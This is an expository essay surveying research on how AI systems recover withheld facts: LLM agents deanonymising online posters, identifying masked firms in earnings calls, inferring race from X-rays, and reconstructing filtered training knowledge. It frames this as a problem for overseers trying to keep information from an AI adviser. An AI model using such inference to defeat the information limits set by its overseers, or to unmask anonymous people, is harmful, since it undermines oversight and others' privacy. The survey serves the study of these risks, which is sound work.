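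To rely on this condition, the overseer would have to know the narrowest range an ideal reader could infer. If she tests a particular AI and it narrows the figure to a range narrower than 0.2, she knows the arrangement is unsafe, but a wider range does not show that the arrangement is safe.

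## Recovering facts removed from texts and images

Researchers have measured how often AI systems recover facts removed from their inputs. The experiments test whether the remaining input contains clues to the removed fact and whether an AI can use them. In some experiments the removed fact is who wrote a set of online posts, and in others it is a company's name or a patient's race. None of the experiments involves a budget or a biased adviser.

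### Personal details in online posts

*Beyond Memorization* (Staab, Vero and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of someone who complains online about always getting stuck at an intersection on their commute, "waiting for a hook turn". The comment names no city, but GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, inferred that the writer lived in Melbourne, because drivers there make this unusual turn. Only a reader who knew about Melbourne's hook turns could have inferred the city from the comment.

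Staab and colleagues collected 5,814 comments from 520 Reddit profiles. They read the comments themselves and recorded what they could infer about each writer's age, sex, location, place of birth, education, occupation, income and relationship status. Then they gave the comments to nine language models. The best model's first guess matched the human label about 85% of the time, and one of its first three guesses matched about 95% of the time. It cost about 1/100 as much as the human readers and took about 1/240 of the time. The human readers could also see which forum each comment came from and search the web in difficult cases, while the models had only the comments.

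These percentages cover only details that human readers had inferred. The readers filled in 1,184 of 4,160 possible entries, eight for each of 520 people. The percentages don't measure how well a model would do on the rest, where the readers found no usable clue.

Staab and colleagues also ran the comments through existing anonymisation tools, which find and delete names, places and similar items. The models could still infer many of the details, including location and age, from the regional slang, local phrases and context that the tools left in place.

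### From details to names

Many people share a city or an occupation, so inferring such details does not by itself identify anyone. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI agents, meaning language models that can search the web and decide on their own next steps, could go on to name the person. They chose 338 users of Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers, whose identities they knew because the users had linked to their LinkedIn profiles. A language model then summarised each user's posts, keeping employers, universities, interests and approximate ages but removing names, account names, personal web addresses and anything else that would lead directly to the person in a search.

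The agent named 251 people and was right about 226 of them. Its *precision*, the share of its guesses that were right, was 90%. Its *recall*, the share of all 338 users it correctly identified, was 67%. In nearly all the remaining cases it named nobody. Both numbers are needed because a system that made one correct guess and then stopped would have perfect precision but almost no recall.

Lermen and colleagues repeated the test on three smaller groups. Each attempt cost between $1 and $4.

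| Group | Correctly named | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hacker News users | 226 of 338 | 67% | 90% |
| Academics on Reddit | 13 of 25 | 52% | 72% |
| Reddit users asking for career advice | 9 of 36 | 25% | 90% |
| Scientists in redacted interviews | 9 of 33 | 27% | 82% |

The interviews are the most realistic case, because someone had edited them to protect real participants. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, had published 125 conversations in which an AI interviewer asked scientists how they used AI in their work. Lermen and colleagues ran their agent on the interviews of the 33 scientists who had talked about their past research, and it proposed names for 11 of them. The researchers had no answer key, so they checked each name by hand and rejected two because the interview contradicted the person's academic record. They say they cannot fully verify the other nine.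 Tianshi Li had earlier identified 6 of 24 scientists from the same set of interviews.

The career-advice group shows that identifying people depends heavily on the details they reveal. Most users in this group had discussed software engineering in general terms without mentioning an employer or a project, and the agent named nobody in 26 of the 36 cases.

### Better readers and more traces

When an agent can search the web, it is hard to separate the language model's contribution from the search engine's. Lermen and colleagues therefore also set a matching task with a fixed list of candidates. They tried to match 987 LinkedIn profiles to the same people's accounts among about 89,000 Hacker News users, again after removing direct identifiers. They adjusted how cautiously each method guessed so that they could compare the methods at the same precision.

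At 99% precision, an older method that counts shared attributes, such as employers and programming languages, found 0.1% of the accounts. A method that uses a language model to compare the meaning of profiles found 4.4%. When a more capable model also reasoned about the closest candidates, recall rose to 45.1%, or 36.0% when the researchers limited how much it reasoned. (The paper's separate analysis of how recall varies with the number of candidates gives 33.0% for what appears to be the same test.) All these methods started from the same posts, so the increase came from interpreting them better. This is good evidence that a more capable AI can find connections that a weaker one misses.

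A harder task produced much lower figures. Lermen and colleagues took 9,781 Reddit users who had discussed films both in a large general forum and in smaller specialised ones, and treated each person's posts in the general forum and in the specialised ones as separate accounts. The models received only which films each account had mentioned, when, and roughly what its owner thought of them. A person's two accounts had 2.5 films in common on average. Recall at 99% precision was 2.8%, compared with 0% for the older method.

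At 90% precision, the models matched 3.1% of the people whose two accounts had one film in common and 48.1% of those with ten or more. A staffing plan and several months of correspondence would probably be more like the accounts with ten or more shared films, since many of their details depend on the same budget.

Recall falls slowly as the number of candidates grows. In the LinkedIn task, recall at 90% precision was 90% with ten candidates, 68% with 1,000 and 55% with 89,000. Lermen and colleagues fitted a line to these results, in which recall falls by about 9 percentage points with every tenfold increase in candidates. Extended far beyond the data, the line gives about 45% for a million candidates and 27% for a hundred million. They describe a similar extrapolation in another task as coarse.

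These tests assume that the right person is on the list. In a further task, the researchers split Reddit users' histories into an earlier and a later part at least a year apart, and matched the two parts for about a third of users at 99% precision. They calculated that even if only one account in 10,000 had a match, the models would find at least 9% of the matches at 90% precision. This estimate is weak because the test was much too small to establish the low error rate it requires. To reach 90% precision, the models could wrongly match only about one in a million of the accounts without a match, and the test included about 5,000 such accounts. The models made no mistakes on those accounts, but a single one would have lowered the calculated precision to about 4%.

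### How far the results carry over

The people in these tests are probably easier to identify than most anonymous writers. Someone who links to their LinkedIn profile has no strong wish to hide and is likely to have mentioned their employer or work freely. Two halves of one person's history are also more alike than an official account and a secret one. Lermen and colleagues accept that, for these reasons, their recall figures may be too high. They expect the rate of wrong guesses to carry over to real cases, since nothing about an ordinary profile should make a cautious system guess wrongly more often. But precision also depends on the number of right guesses. If that number fell by half while the number of wrong guesses stayed the same, a precision of 90% would fall to 82%.

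The models' training data may also have included some of the posts. Lermen and colleagues suspect that most models were trained on Hacker News and Reddit but not LinkedIn. They point out that recall improved when the models reasoned for longer, which would be surprising if they were relying only on memory. Whether the models inferred or remembered the answers would matter little to an overseer, since her adviser's side knowledge includes whatever it remembers.

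In the view of Lermen and colleagues, a skilled investigator would recognise the same clues as the models, and the main change is that following them can now be done for a few dollars instead of taking hours of work. They do not claim that the models surpass human skill. For an overseer, this makes the third premise easier to satisfy. Her secret may be at risk from an AI that is no better than a good investigator, if it reads everything she gives it as closely as an investigator would.

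Nobody has tested whether the rates from the matching tasks apply to the budget example. If the adviser worked out the exact figure in 45.1% of cases and otherwise knew only which fifth it fell in, an unsuspecting overseer's expected loss would rise from 0.0033 to about 0.0069. At a rate of 2.8%, it would rise only to about 0.0036. This calculation is optimistic because recall at 99% precision includes only near-certain identifications, and even a slight hint made the adviser exaggerate in the fifths example.

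### Financial texts without names or dates

Finance researchers test whether language models can predict share prices or company results from old documents. A model trained after the events may instead reproduce outcomes from its training data, a problem known as *look-ahead bias*. Researchers usually mask company names and dates, hoping the model will then have to rely on the text itself. Masking works only if the model cannot identify the company from what remains.

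Glasserman and Lin (2023), in *Assessing Look-Ahead Bias in Stock Return Predictions Generated By GPT Sentiment Analysis*, replaced company names in news headlines with a made-up word, but noted that most models would still recognise Apple in a headline about the release of a new iPhone. *Can Blindfolded LLMs Still Trade?* (2026) therefore also masks the names of products and subsidiaries.

Engelberg, Manela, Mullins and Vulicevic went further with a procedure they call *entity neutering*. One language model masks every identifying term and paraphrases the text, repeating this until a second model no longer recognises the company. Lopez-Lira, Tang and Zhu (2025), in *The Memorization Problem*, applied this approach to transcripts of earnings calls, in which executives discuss their company's results with investors. They then asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, to name the company. It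 was right for 65.8% of calls by large firms, 40.8% of those by medium-sized firms and 30.9% of those by small ones, and it was right every time for Apple, Meta and Microsoft.

One of the calls came from the furniture company Ethan Allen. The masked text had placeholders for every name, place, date and amount, but it still mentioned a retail division, wholesale backlogs, design centres, a large order that the customer had asked to delay, and a change in tax laws. GPT-4o gave the correct company, quarter and year. None of these clues identifies Ethan Allen by itself, but few companies would fit all of them.

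Dates were generally harder to recover than names. GPT-4o placed 93% of Apple's calls in the right quarter, but only about 2% of Meta's. It identified the year correctly for 45% of the calls by large firms and 33% of those by small ones.

Companies were much harder to identify from shorter texts. Given one masked headline at a time, GPT-4o named the right company for 7.5% of headlines about the largest tenth of firms, compared with 1.4% for random guessing among them. For the smallest tenth, it was right 0.6% of the time, compared with 0.2% by chance. On headlines published after its training data ended, its accuracy was near or below chance for firms of every size.

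That last result suggests that the model was relying on its memory of particular events. But when Lopez-Lira and colleagues gave it at least ten headlines about one firm from the same month, it named the firm in 21% of cases from the training period and 29% of cases from after it. The later sample contains only 133 cases and may include a different mix of firms, so the increase means little. Still, GPT-4o could often identify a company from news it had never seen, presumably because it knew what sort of news that company tends to make. An overseer therefore can't assume that a figure is safe just because it dates from after the AI's training ended.

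An easier alternative to masking is to tell the model to ignore what it knows. Lopez-Lira and colleagues told GPT-4o to ignore information from after 2010 and asked it about economic growth in each quarter. When the instruction appeared only in the general directions given before the conversation, the model's estimates were on the correct side of 2.5% for 98% of the quarters after 2010. When they repeated the instruction with the question, it declined to answer for 38 of 51 quarters after 2010. They point out that a model that knew the answer could also refuse, so a refusal does not show that the model lacks the information. *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts* (2025) starts from the premise that masking and instructions fail, and proposes a statistical test of whether a model's forecasts are more accurate where it is more likely to recall the outcome.

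### Race in X-rays

An overseer could at least hire a good investigator to check a text file for clues before handing it over. Research on medical images shows why it would not be reassuring if the investigator found none.

Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022), in *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, trained models to predict patients' self-reported race from X-rays and other scans alone. Clinical experts cannot do this from the same images. The preprint, *Reading Race* (2021), reports scores of 0.91 for limb X-rays, 0.92 for neck X-rays and between 0.82 and 0.84 for mammograms. The score is roughly the chance that the model ranks a random patient from a group above a random patient from outside it, so guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect model would score 1. The researchers checked whether differences in patients' body build or diseases explained the result, and found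 that they did not. The models also still worked on images that the researchers had cropped or heavily degraded.

Later researchers have looked for what lets models identify a patient's race from X-rays. *The Impact of Preprocessing Methods on Racial Encoding and Model Robustness* (2026) reviews several of their findings. Burns and colleagues reduced each image to a count of the pixels in each shade of grey, and a model could still identify race from the counts. Other work found that the patient's position relative to the X-ray machine contributes a great deal. *RadDiff* (2026) trained a model on 15,000 chest X-rays, divided equally among White, Asian and Black patients, and used a program to describe in words how the groups of images differed. The paper attributes most of the model's success to circumstances such as how the hospital took the picture, and little to biology.

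Research on ultrasound videos of the heart supports this explanation. *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging* reports that models could predict patients' age and sex from such videos, including at hospitals whose data they had not been trained on. They predicted race less accurately, and those predictions transferred poorly between hospitals. The models seemed to rely on other characteristics that happened to differ between racial groups in the training data. Velichkovska, Gjoreski and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in vital signs?*, report that models can also learn race or ethnicity from patients' vital signs alone.

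If the link between an image and a patient's race depends on a hospital's equipment and routines, it may not hold at another hospital. The information is also hard to remove, because an overseer cannot delete the feature that carries it without knowing which feature that is. Cropping and blurring help little if the information is spread across the whole image.

These experiments are strong evidence that removed facts can be inferred from what remains, but weaker evidence that an AI adviser would infer them. The researchers trained their models to predict race on thousands of labelled examples. A model trained to diagnose a disease has no race labels and may never learn the connection. *The Impact of Preprocessing Methods on Racial Encoding and Model Robustness* describes evidence that models trained to diagnose a single disease contain about as much information about race as a model trained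 on ordinary photographs, so they seem to make little or no use of race. If an AI adviser had read many past projects along with their budgets, however, those budgets would serve as labels.

### What stronger removal achieves

Entity neutering has produced better results on news than on earnings calls. An abstract published by the University of Chile for a talk by Mullins, one of the method's inventors, describes a test on more than 500,000 financial news articles. After neutering, ChatGPT and other models identified the company no more often than chance. The abstract also says the method works on longer documents, including earnings calls, but Lopez-Lira and colleagues found that GPT-4o could still identify between a third and two thirds of the firms in such calls. News articles are usually shorter, which probably explains much of the difference.

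The procedure also stops when one model fails to recognise the company, though a stronger model might succeed. Lopez-Lira and colleagues add that even a model that could not name the company might recognise the industry and the state of the economy, and remember how similar firms fared.

Evidence from other kinds of document is mixed. According to Lermen and colleagues, Nyffenegger and colleagues found that language models often recognised people in masked Wikipedia articles but struggled with anonymised court decisions. Xin and colleagues found that medical records and chatbot conversations still revealed sensitive details after commercial software removed personal information. Staab and several co-authors have since used language models as anonymisers, which can rewrite the slang and context that older tools miss. Lermen and colleagues consider this a more targeted defence for ordinary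 text but say some clues remain.

Masking worked best when the input contained only numbers. In *From Knowing to Doing*, Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) built a simulated stock market from the real price histories of companies in the CSI 300, an index of 300 large Chinese firms. They replaced the names and dates with codes, then asked ten recent models to identify the company and date in 200 cases. No model named the right company on its first guess more than 3.0% of the time, or within five guesses more than 10.2% of the time. No model gave both the right company within five guesses and a date within seven trading days of the correct one in more than 1.5% of cases.

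Zhu and colleagues describe these results as close to chance, which is fair for the combined test. But five random guesses among 300 companies would include the right one only 1.7% of the time, and the best model did about six times better. The protection may also be temporary, because the masked figures come from real price movements, and anyone with a database of past prices could probably match them to a company. The models had no such database and could not recall enough prices to make the match.

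### What removal costs

Models can do some tasks about as well when names and dates are masked. In Zhu and colleagues' market, the model they studied most closely lost 2.1% in a typical run when it could see names and dates and 1.8% when it could not. It had the same numbers to work with either way, and those were what it needed. But its reasoning changed. With names visible, it recommended buying more of a company because it was a "defensive blue-chip", a judgement that nothing in the price data supported. Given the same numbers without names, it declined to trade in all 25 trials.

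Masking does more damage to tasks that depend on understanding a text. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Anonymization and Information Loss*, give the example of a firm about to lay off 10,000 employees. The layoffs are a sign of worse trouble at a retailer near bankruptcy, but may be a sign of discipline at a profitable technology company. After masking, both announcements say that an unnamed firm will lay off an unstated number of people.

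To measure the loss, Wu and colleagues asked GPT-4o-mini, a smaller version of GPT-4o, to read earnings calls and estimate how likely each company was to have its credit rating lowered within a year. They used calls from after the model's training data ended, so it could not have remembered the outcomes. Its estimates from the original transcripts predicted the downgrades best. Estimates from masked transcripts were still informative, but they added no statistically significant information beyond the estimates from the originals. This held for both simple masking, which replaces names and numbers with placeholders, and entity neutering. The results were much the same with larger models, on several other prediction tasks, and on a set of short news headlines.

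The Chilean abstract reports more favourable results. A model's judgements of whether an article was good or bad news for the company matched before and after neutering more than 90% of the time, and predicted share prices about equally well. But that comparison includes only articles in which the model no longer recognised the company. Judging whether news is good or bad is also easier than estimating the risk of a downgrade.

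Wu and colleagues then restored one kind of detail at a time. Numbers and dates recovered much of the lost accuracy, and so did the names of companies and people. Place names recovered less, and no single category restored the original accuracy. They also asked the model to assess ten separate credit risks and quote a passage to support each assessment. About 41% of the loss arose because masking removed the relevant passage or led the model to a different one, and the rest because the model cited the same passage but judged it differently without the surrounding details.

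Numbers, dates and names are also what an overseer would mask first to hide a project's budget, and masking them may make the file less useful without keeping the budget secret. She can at least estimate the loss of usefulness. Wu and colleagues propose the *anonymization gap*, which compares a model's answer on the original document with its answer on the masked one, after allowing for the average effect of masking. It can be calculated without knowing how events turned out. In their data, predictions from masked documents were less reliable when the gap was larger. To use the measure, the overseer would have to show the original file to a separate copy of the AI and keep that copy's answers from her adviser. A small gap would suggest that the masked file is still useful, but it would not show whether the adviser can work out what she removed.

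## Recovering facts removed from training data

Removing information from a file does not remove what the AI already knows. In the exclusive-or example, any AI that already had the key could recover the withheld bit from a file that looked like random noise. But developers choose a model's training data, so they could try to keep it from learning the key. The overseer would then control both of the AI's sources of information, its input and its side knowledge.

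A language model gets most of its knowledge from *pretraining*, in which it reads billions of *tokens* (words or pieces of words) and learns to predict each one from those before it. To keep a subject out of the model, developers can *filter* this text, using a program to find and remove passages about the subject before training.

In the budget example, the withheld figure is newer than the AI's training data, so the data doesn't contain it and filtering can't remove it. The overseer would instead want to remove the knowledge that lets the AI interpret the file, such as the price of the harbour contract, the department's old accounts and what engineers earn. But an AI that doesn't know what engineers earn will find it hard both to estimate the cost of a team of twelve and to say whether the team is too expensive, which may be what the overseer wants to ask it.

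Filtering the training data protects the overseer only if the AI can't reconstruct the missing knowledge from the remaining text and doesn't learn it later.

### Facts that no single document contains

Treutlein, Choi and colleagues (2024), in *Connecting the Dots*, tested whether a language model can piece together a fact from training examples that each reveal only a little of it. They gave Paris, São Paulo, Tokyo, New York and Lagos code names such as "City 50337". They then *fine-tuned* GPT-3.5, GPT-4's predecessor, by training it further on a narrow set of examples. Most examples gave the distance or compass direction between a coded city and a known city at least 2,000 km away. The researchers changed each distance randomly by up to 200 km so that the model could not simply match it to a memorized figure.

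A city 11,800 km from Santiago could be anywhere on a ring around the globe. Its distance from a second city usually leaves two possible places, where the rings cross, and its distance from a third usually settles which is right. The examples gave distances from each coded city to about 500 known cities. An ideal reader could average out the random errors in these distances and locate the coded city to within roughly 10 km, although no example names it.

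Treutlein and colleagues fine-tuned ten models, each on 25,225 examples with its own set of code names. They then asked each model which city a code name stood for, without repeating any of the examples or letting the model reason in writing. On average, the models named the right city 56% of the time. The researchers also asked the models to pick a common local food from five options, with the wrong options taken from neighbouring countries. The models gave the right food a probability of 57%, compared with 20% for random guessing. To answer, a model had to work out the country and recall what people eat there without writing down either step.

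This is an example of *out-of-context reasoning*, in which a model reaches a conclusion from facts it learned in training, with none of the reasoning written in its prompt or answer. It is a problem for filtering because a developer could delete every statement that City 50337 is Paris and the model would still infer it.

The setup helped the models in some ways. Their instructions specified that each code stood for a real city, which narrowed the possible answers. The cities were also famous. In earlier trials with Ankara as the hidden city, GPT-3.5 answered Istanbul, even when the examples included distances to nearby places in Turkey. Its bias toward well-known cities outweighed the evidence. On the other hand, the models' predictions of new distances were off by 283 km on average, so they extracted much less from the examples than an ideal reader could have.

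The other four tasks had hidden facts of different kinds.

| Hidden fact | What a training example showed | Result for GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Which side a coin favours, and how strongly | The result of one flip | Better than chance on the side, poor on how strongly |
| A rule such as "add 14" | A number and what the rule turns it into | Correct definitions of most simple rules, trouble with rules that both multiply and add |
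| Which two of five rules produced the data | Three numbers and their results, with no name for the rule | Poor, though better than the comparison |
| The values of several variables, each 0 or 1 | Whether the sum of some of them is odd or even | An average probability of 80% for the correct value |

The last task is a larger version of the exclusive-or example. If one example shows that A + B is odd, A and B are each still as likely to be 0 as 1. If another shows that A + B + C is even, C must be 1. If a third shows that B + C is odd, B is 0 and A is 1. Someone checking the examples one at a time could not learn the value of any variable. The model still recovered most of the values, although it was trained only to predict whether sums were odd or even.

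The coin task shows that a model can answer a question wrongly and still contain information about the right answer. It takes at least 122 flips to tell with 90% confidence whether a coin lands heads 70% or 80% of the time. When the researchers asked which kind of coin it was, all the models preferred 80%, so an overseer who asked one model one question would have learned nothing from its answer. But the models that had seen the 80% coin preferred that answer more strongly. By comparing the probabilities that the models gave to 80%, the researchers could tell which coin a model had seen for 22 of 24 GPT-3.5 models and all eight GPT-4 models.

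Treutlein and colleagues also put up to 200 of the examples in the prompt of an ordinary GPT-3.5, again without letting it reason in writing. It did worse than the fine-tuned models on every task and essentially failed on the cities, the coins and the odd-or-even sums. This suggests that the fine-tuned models had worked out the hidden facts during training and did not have to do so when asked. The result also means that showing a set of documents to one model is a poor test of what another would learn by training on them.

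GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on all four tasks. In the task about cities, its typical error in predicting distances was about 180 km, compared with about 280 km for GPT-3.5. On the other three tasks, it predicted new examples no better than GPT-3.5 did, but it better answered questions about the hidden facts. The two models may differ in design as well as size, so the comparison can't show that size was the reason.

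The results were also erratic. GPT-3.5 correctly defined "subtract 1" about 65% of the time but showed no ability to define "add 5", often answering "add 2" or "add 3" instead. Treutlein and colleagues concluded that the models of 2024 were unlikely to piece together dangerous knowledge this way, because such knowledge would be more complex and the evidence for it would be scattered among irrelevant text. AI systems have improved a great deal since then, so the failures are much weaker evidence about a current AI adviser than the successes, which are still good evidence.

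### Removing a whole subject

Developers can filter out a subject by removing everything written about it, which also removes much of the indirect evidence. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) did this in *Deep Ignorance* with the biology most relevant to biological weapons, and tested the models on harmless facts that stood in for dangerous ones.

They trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion *parameters* (the numbers that training adjusts) and on 550 billion tokens. Their stronger filter removed every document that contained at least two terms from a keyword list, which was about 8.4% of the documents in the main stage of training and 9.4% in a shorter final stage. In a milder version, a second program checked the flagged documents in the final stage and put back those that were about something else, so only 5.0% were removed from that stage. Filtering took less than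 1% of the computing needed for training.

The standard multiple-choice test for the removed knowledge can overstate what a model knows. A model that always picks the longest answer scores 46%, while random guessing among four options gives 25%. O'Brien and colleagues therefore dropped the questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also made a version in which the model rates each answer without seeing the others. On that version, the models trained on the filtered data did no better than chance. On the multiple-choice version, they did worse than a model trained on unfiltered data but retained some ability to pick the right answer, perhaps by recognising what right answers tend to look like. Tests of general knowledge and common sense showed no apparent loss overall.

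A model might score low but still have the knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues therefore compared their filtered models with models that had learned about biological threats and then been through *circuit breaking*, a treatment that scrambles a model's internal processing of chosen topics. The scores were similar at first. The researchers then trained both kinds of model further on unrelated Wikipedia text. The circuit-broken models soon regained the knowledge, while the filtered models' scores did not change. This is the best evidence that the filtered models lacked the facts.

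Filtering whole documents can miss passages on the forbidden subject in documents about something else, and those passages can be enough for a model to learn from. GPT-2, a 2019 language model, learned basic French from occasional French phrases in English documents. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, cite this example and propose filtering individual tokens instead. They tried to remove medicine while keeping biology, in models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. One version left the medical words in the text as context but did not train the models to predict them. The other replaced those words with a blank marker.

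With blank markers, the largest model predicted medical text only about as well as an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the computing power. When the researchers removed whole documents instead, the figure was about 1/30. Both kinds of filtered model scored around chance on two sets of medical exam questions. Filtering tokens slightly lowered the scores in biology, the subject closest to medicine, and did not affect other subjects. The paper reports in one place that the models' written answers to common health questions became 10 times less accurate, and in another that they became up to 20 times less accurate. One model answered that bone cysts are "a type of bacteria". The models could still tell medical text from other text almost as well as unfiltered ones.

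The result depends heavily on how well the filter identifies the subject. Rathi and Radford's best filter disagreed with their reference labels on about 11% of tokens. When they added random errors, even a small increase made the filtering much less effective. A developer can compensate by removing anything that might be about the subject, but the model then does worse on everything else too.

A budget would be harder to protect by filtering training data than medical knowledge would. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works best for precise knowledge that appears in a small share of the training documents. Other researchers have had mixed results from filtering out toxic text to make models better behaved. A general sense of what things cost is also spread across ordinary text, such as job advertisements, news reports and complaints about rent. Removing all of it would damage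 far more than a neighbouring subject, and the overseer's adviser needs to understand costs to advise her on the project.

### Regaining the knowledge

A filtered model can still learn facts from what it reads in its prompt. O'Brien and colleagues used a language model to write 1,000 questions about biological threats from the abstracts of research papers. When the prompt included the abstract with the answer, the filtered models did well, as did the unfiltered model. So removing the price of the harbour contract from the training data makes little difference if the file mentions that price.

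The abstracts stated the answers outright, but a budget file would usually contain only hints. Someone who knows no medicine may read a list of symptoms without thinking of the disease. The filtered models in Rathi and Radford's experiment showed some sign of this. They often repeated the medical terms in a question but almost always used them wrongly. Filtering might therefore weaken inference from hints even if it does nothing to hide a plain statement. But those models were very small, and a larger one might make better use of unfamiliar terms.

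Circuit breaking did stop models from using the abstracts, even when the abstracts contained the answer. An overseer can't use it this way, because she wants her adviser to read and understand the project's papers. Circuit breaking also failed when O'Brien and colleagues trained the models further on the forbidden subject and then gave them the abstract.

The researchers also tried adding false information to the training data by having a language model rewrite existing documents on the forbidden subject to contain errors. This gave no clear improvement over filtering alone, and it often raised the filtered models' scores on the real facts. The researchers suspect that the false documents made the models familiar enough with the subject to guess better on the test. This result gives an overseer reason to hesitate before planting a false figure in the AI's training data.

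Further training can also restore the knowledge, and researchers disagree widely on how much training that takes. Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, again made medicine the forbidden subject. They removed the documents most related to medicine, which made up 20% of all tokens, and trained models with up to 1.03 billion parameters on the rest. Then they fine-tuned the models on medical research articles until the models could predict new articles as well as an unfiltered model. The table gives the results for the largest models.

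| How the developers kept medicine out | Medical text needed to undo it |
|---|---|
| Removed medical documents | 0.10 million tokens |
| Removed medical documents, then suppressed remaining knowledge after pretraining | 0.15 million tokens |
| Removed medical tokens | 0.23 million tokens |
| Removed medical documents and suppressed the subject throughout pretraining | 2.09 million tokens |

In English, 0.10 million tokens is roughly 75,000 words, or the length of one book. The last row describes Glarou and Jaggi's own method. After every 50 ordinary training steps, they took one step in the opposite direction on some of the removed medical documents, so that the model got worse at predicting them. Undoing the model's ignorance then took about 20 times as many tokens. The method had little effect on general text and a somewhat larger effect on biology. Even so, 2.09 million tokens is only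 0.01% of the text originally used to train the model.

O'Brien and colleagues found much greater resistance to fine-tuning. Their filtered models still showed substantial resistance after training on 305 million tokens about the forbidden biology, some 3,000 times as much text as was enough to undo document filtering in *DETER*.

The two experiments used different models and subjects, and they also measured different things. O'Brien and colleagues asked questions about facts, whereas Glarou and Jaggi measured how well a model predicts medical articles. A model can get better at this prediction by learning how researchers write, without learning much medicine. Regaining the facts themselves therefore probably takes more than one book.

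O'Brien and colleagues expect that people who want to undo the filtering will have trouble finding good text to train on. They say the documents and tests they used cost more than $200,000 to create. But an organisation that fine-tunes an AI on its own correspondence and old project files already has suitable text, and may undo the filtering without meaning to. Even if the organisation left out every document that states a past budget, the AI might still work out the costs from the rest, as GPT-3.5 worked out the cities.

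### Whether the ignorance would survive in a stronger model

None of the filtered models had more than 7 billion parameters. O'Brien and colleagues stopped training theirs once the unfiltered version could answer half the questions on the standard test, and they say their models are weaker than others of the same size. The experiments are good evidence that filtering can produce real ignorance, but models this weak show little about how a highly capable AI would cope with the same gaps in its training.

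Rathi and Radford found that filtering becomes more effective as models grow, but they measured this by comparing each filtered model with an unfiltered one of the same size. Larger filtered models still predicted medical text better than smaller ones, though they improved more slowly with size than unfiltered models did. The overseer's risk depends on how much her adviser can work out, regardless of how much more an unfiltered version could have worked out.

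The comparison between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 suggests that more capable models are better at combining scattered evidence. Rathi and Radford likewise caution that a sufficiently capable model might learn a subject from the few passages their filter missed, or from a few examples it finds with a search tool. If so, filtering could become more effective as models grow to a certain size, then less effective beyond it. They call for tests on models with more than 7 billion parameters.

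Such tests are expensive, since each requires training a large model from scratch, perhaps several times. They also become harder to design as models become more capable. In Rathi and Radford's experiment, models far more capable than the ones being trained helped to label the text that the filter learned from. Developers of the most capable model would have no stronger model to help them identify the passages from which it could learn the removed facts.

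### Models that know nothing after a certain year

Researchers can also test for rediscovery by training a model only on old texts and seeing whether it can work out later discoveries. The debate about the falling apple led to the suggestion that a model trained on texts from before 1915 would be a fair comparison with Einstein. Researchers have since built several models with historical cut-offs, although not all suit that test.

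Developers of a historical language model first have to make sure that it contains no knowledge from after its cut-off date. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) describes such a check on TypewriterLM and other historical models, using 2,344 events from 1700 to 2025. The researchers measured the probability each model assigned to a description of an event together with its year, and also asked the model about the event directly. For the historical models, the descriptions became less probable around the cut-off and stayed so afterwards, as expected if the filtering had worked. A correct answer about a later event probably means that later text leaked into the training data. A correct answer about an earlier event can also come from a leak, because the training data may include a modern account of it.

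Talkie-1930 is a larger model of this type, with 13 billion parameters. According to Machine Heart's *Can a Pre‑1930 Language Model Infer Einstein’s Relativity?*, a team led by Alec Radford, David Duvenaud and Nick Levine trained it on English texts published before 1931. Einstein had published his theory by 1915, so that cut-off is too late to test the question in the article's title. *Talkie*, an online essay about the model, describes a different test. The researchers gave the model examples of Python, a modern programming language, in its prompt and asked it to write programs. In early tests, it did far worse than modern models. The examples gave it new information, so the test measures how well it learns from its input as well as what it can work out from old texts.

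Machina Mirabilis comes closer to the original suggestion. AI Productivity's *Can an LLM Trained Only on Pre-1900 Text Rediscover Modern Physics?* describes it as a 3.3-billion-parameter model that the researcher Michael Hla trained on about 22 billion tokens of text from before 1900. Hla wanted to know whether it could arrive at modern physics by itself. It failed to discover relativity or quantum physics, according to Berecki's *Ništa od umjetnog Einsteina*, a Croatian news item. The failure is weak evidence of what a stronger model could do. Machina Mirabilis had less than half as many parameters as the models in *Deep Ignorance* and was trained on about 1/25 as much text, so it may not have learned pre-1900 physics well enough to go beyond it.

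In *LLMs can't jump*, Tom Zahavy of Google DeepMind (2026) argues that much larger language models would fail too. He distinguishes *abduction*, which proposes an explanation for something surprising, from deduction, which draws conclusions from given rules, and induction, which finds patterns in data. According to The Decoder's summary of the argument, *Language models can't spark scientific revolutions, but world models might*, AI models learn from the difference between their predictions and what they observe. Einstein had almost no such difference to work with, because Newton's theory fitted the observations very well apart from a small drift in Mercury's orbit, which astronomers had blamed on an undiscovered planet. Zahavy thinks an AI would also have added a planet instead of rethinking space and time. He accepts that a language model could probably derive general relativity if given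 Einstein's starting assumptions.

A believer in ideal induction could reply that a reasoner may replace a theory that makes no large errors because a simpler one fits the same data. Zahavy denies that finding shorter descriptions of the data is enough to explain discoveries made with so few observations. His paper is a philosophical argument supported by one historical case, and the models with historical cut-offs are still too weak to settle the matter.

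Zahavy distinguishes inventing a new kind of explanation from choosing the most plausible of several known ones, as a doctor does when matching symptoms to a disease. He agrees that language models can do the latter. An AI usually doesn't need to invent a new kind of explanation to infer an overseer's secret. For example, an AI estimating a project's budget already knows what a budget is, and the answer is a number within a familiar range, so it could come close to the figure even if it were incapable of discovering relativity.

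## Inferring from gaps, questions and test settings

Masking a document and filtering training data both remove facts. But the removal can itself be evidence of the missing fact, as can the overseer's question and the setting in which she asks it. Deleting more text does not remove these clues and sometimes creates more of them.

### When a gap gives the fact away

Suppose every project file has a line for the result of last year's audit, and a clerk blacks out the line only when the auditors found a problem, which they did in one project in ten. An AI that knows the clerk's habit, or has worked it out from enough files, can conclude from a black bar that the project has a problem, even though it can't read the words underneath.

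If the clerk also blacks out one good result in twenty for unrelated reasons, the bar is weaker evidence. Out of 1,000 projects, 100 have a problem and a bar, and 45 of the other 900 have a bar. So 100 of the 145 projects with a bar, or about 69%, have a problem. The probability stays at 10% only if the clerk blacks out good and bad results equally often.

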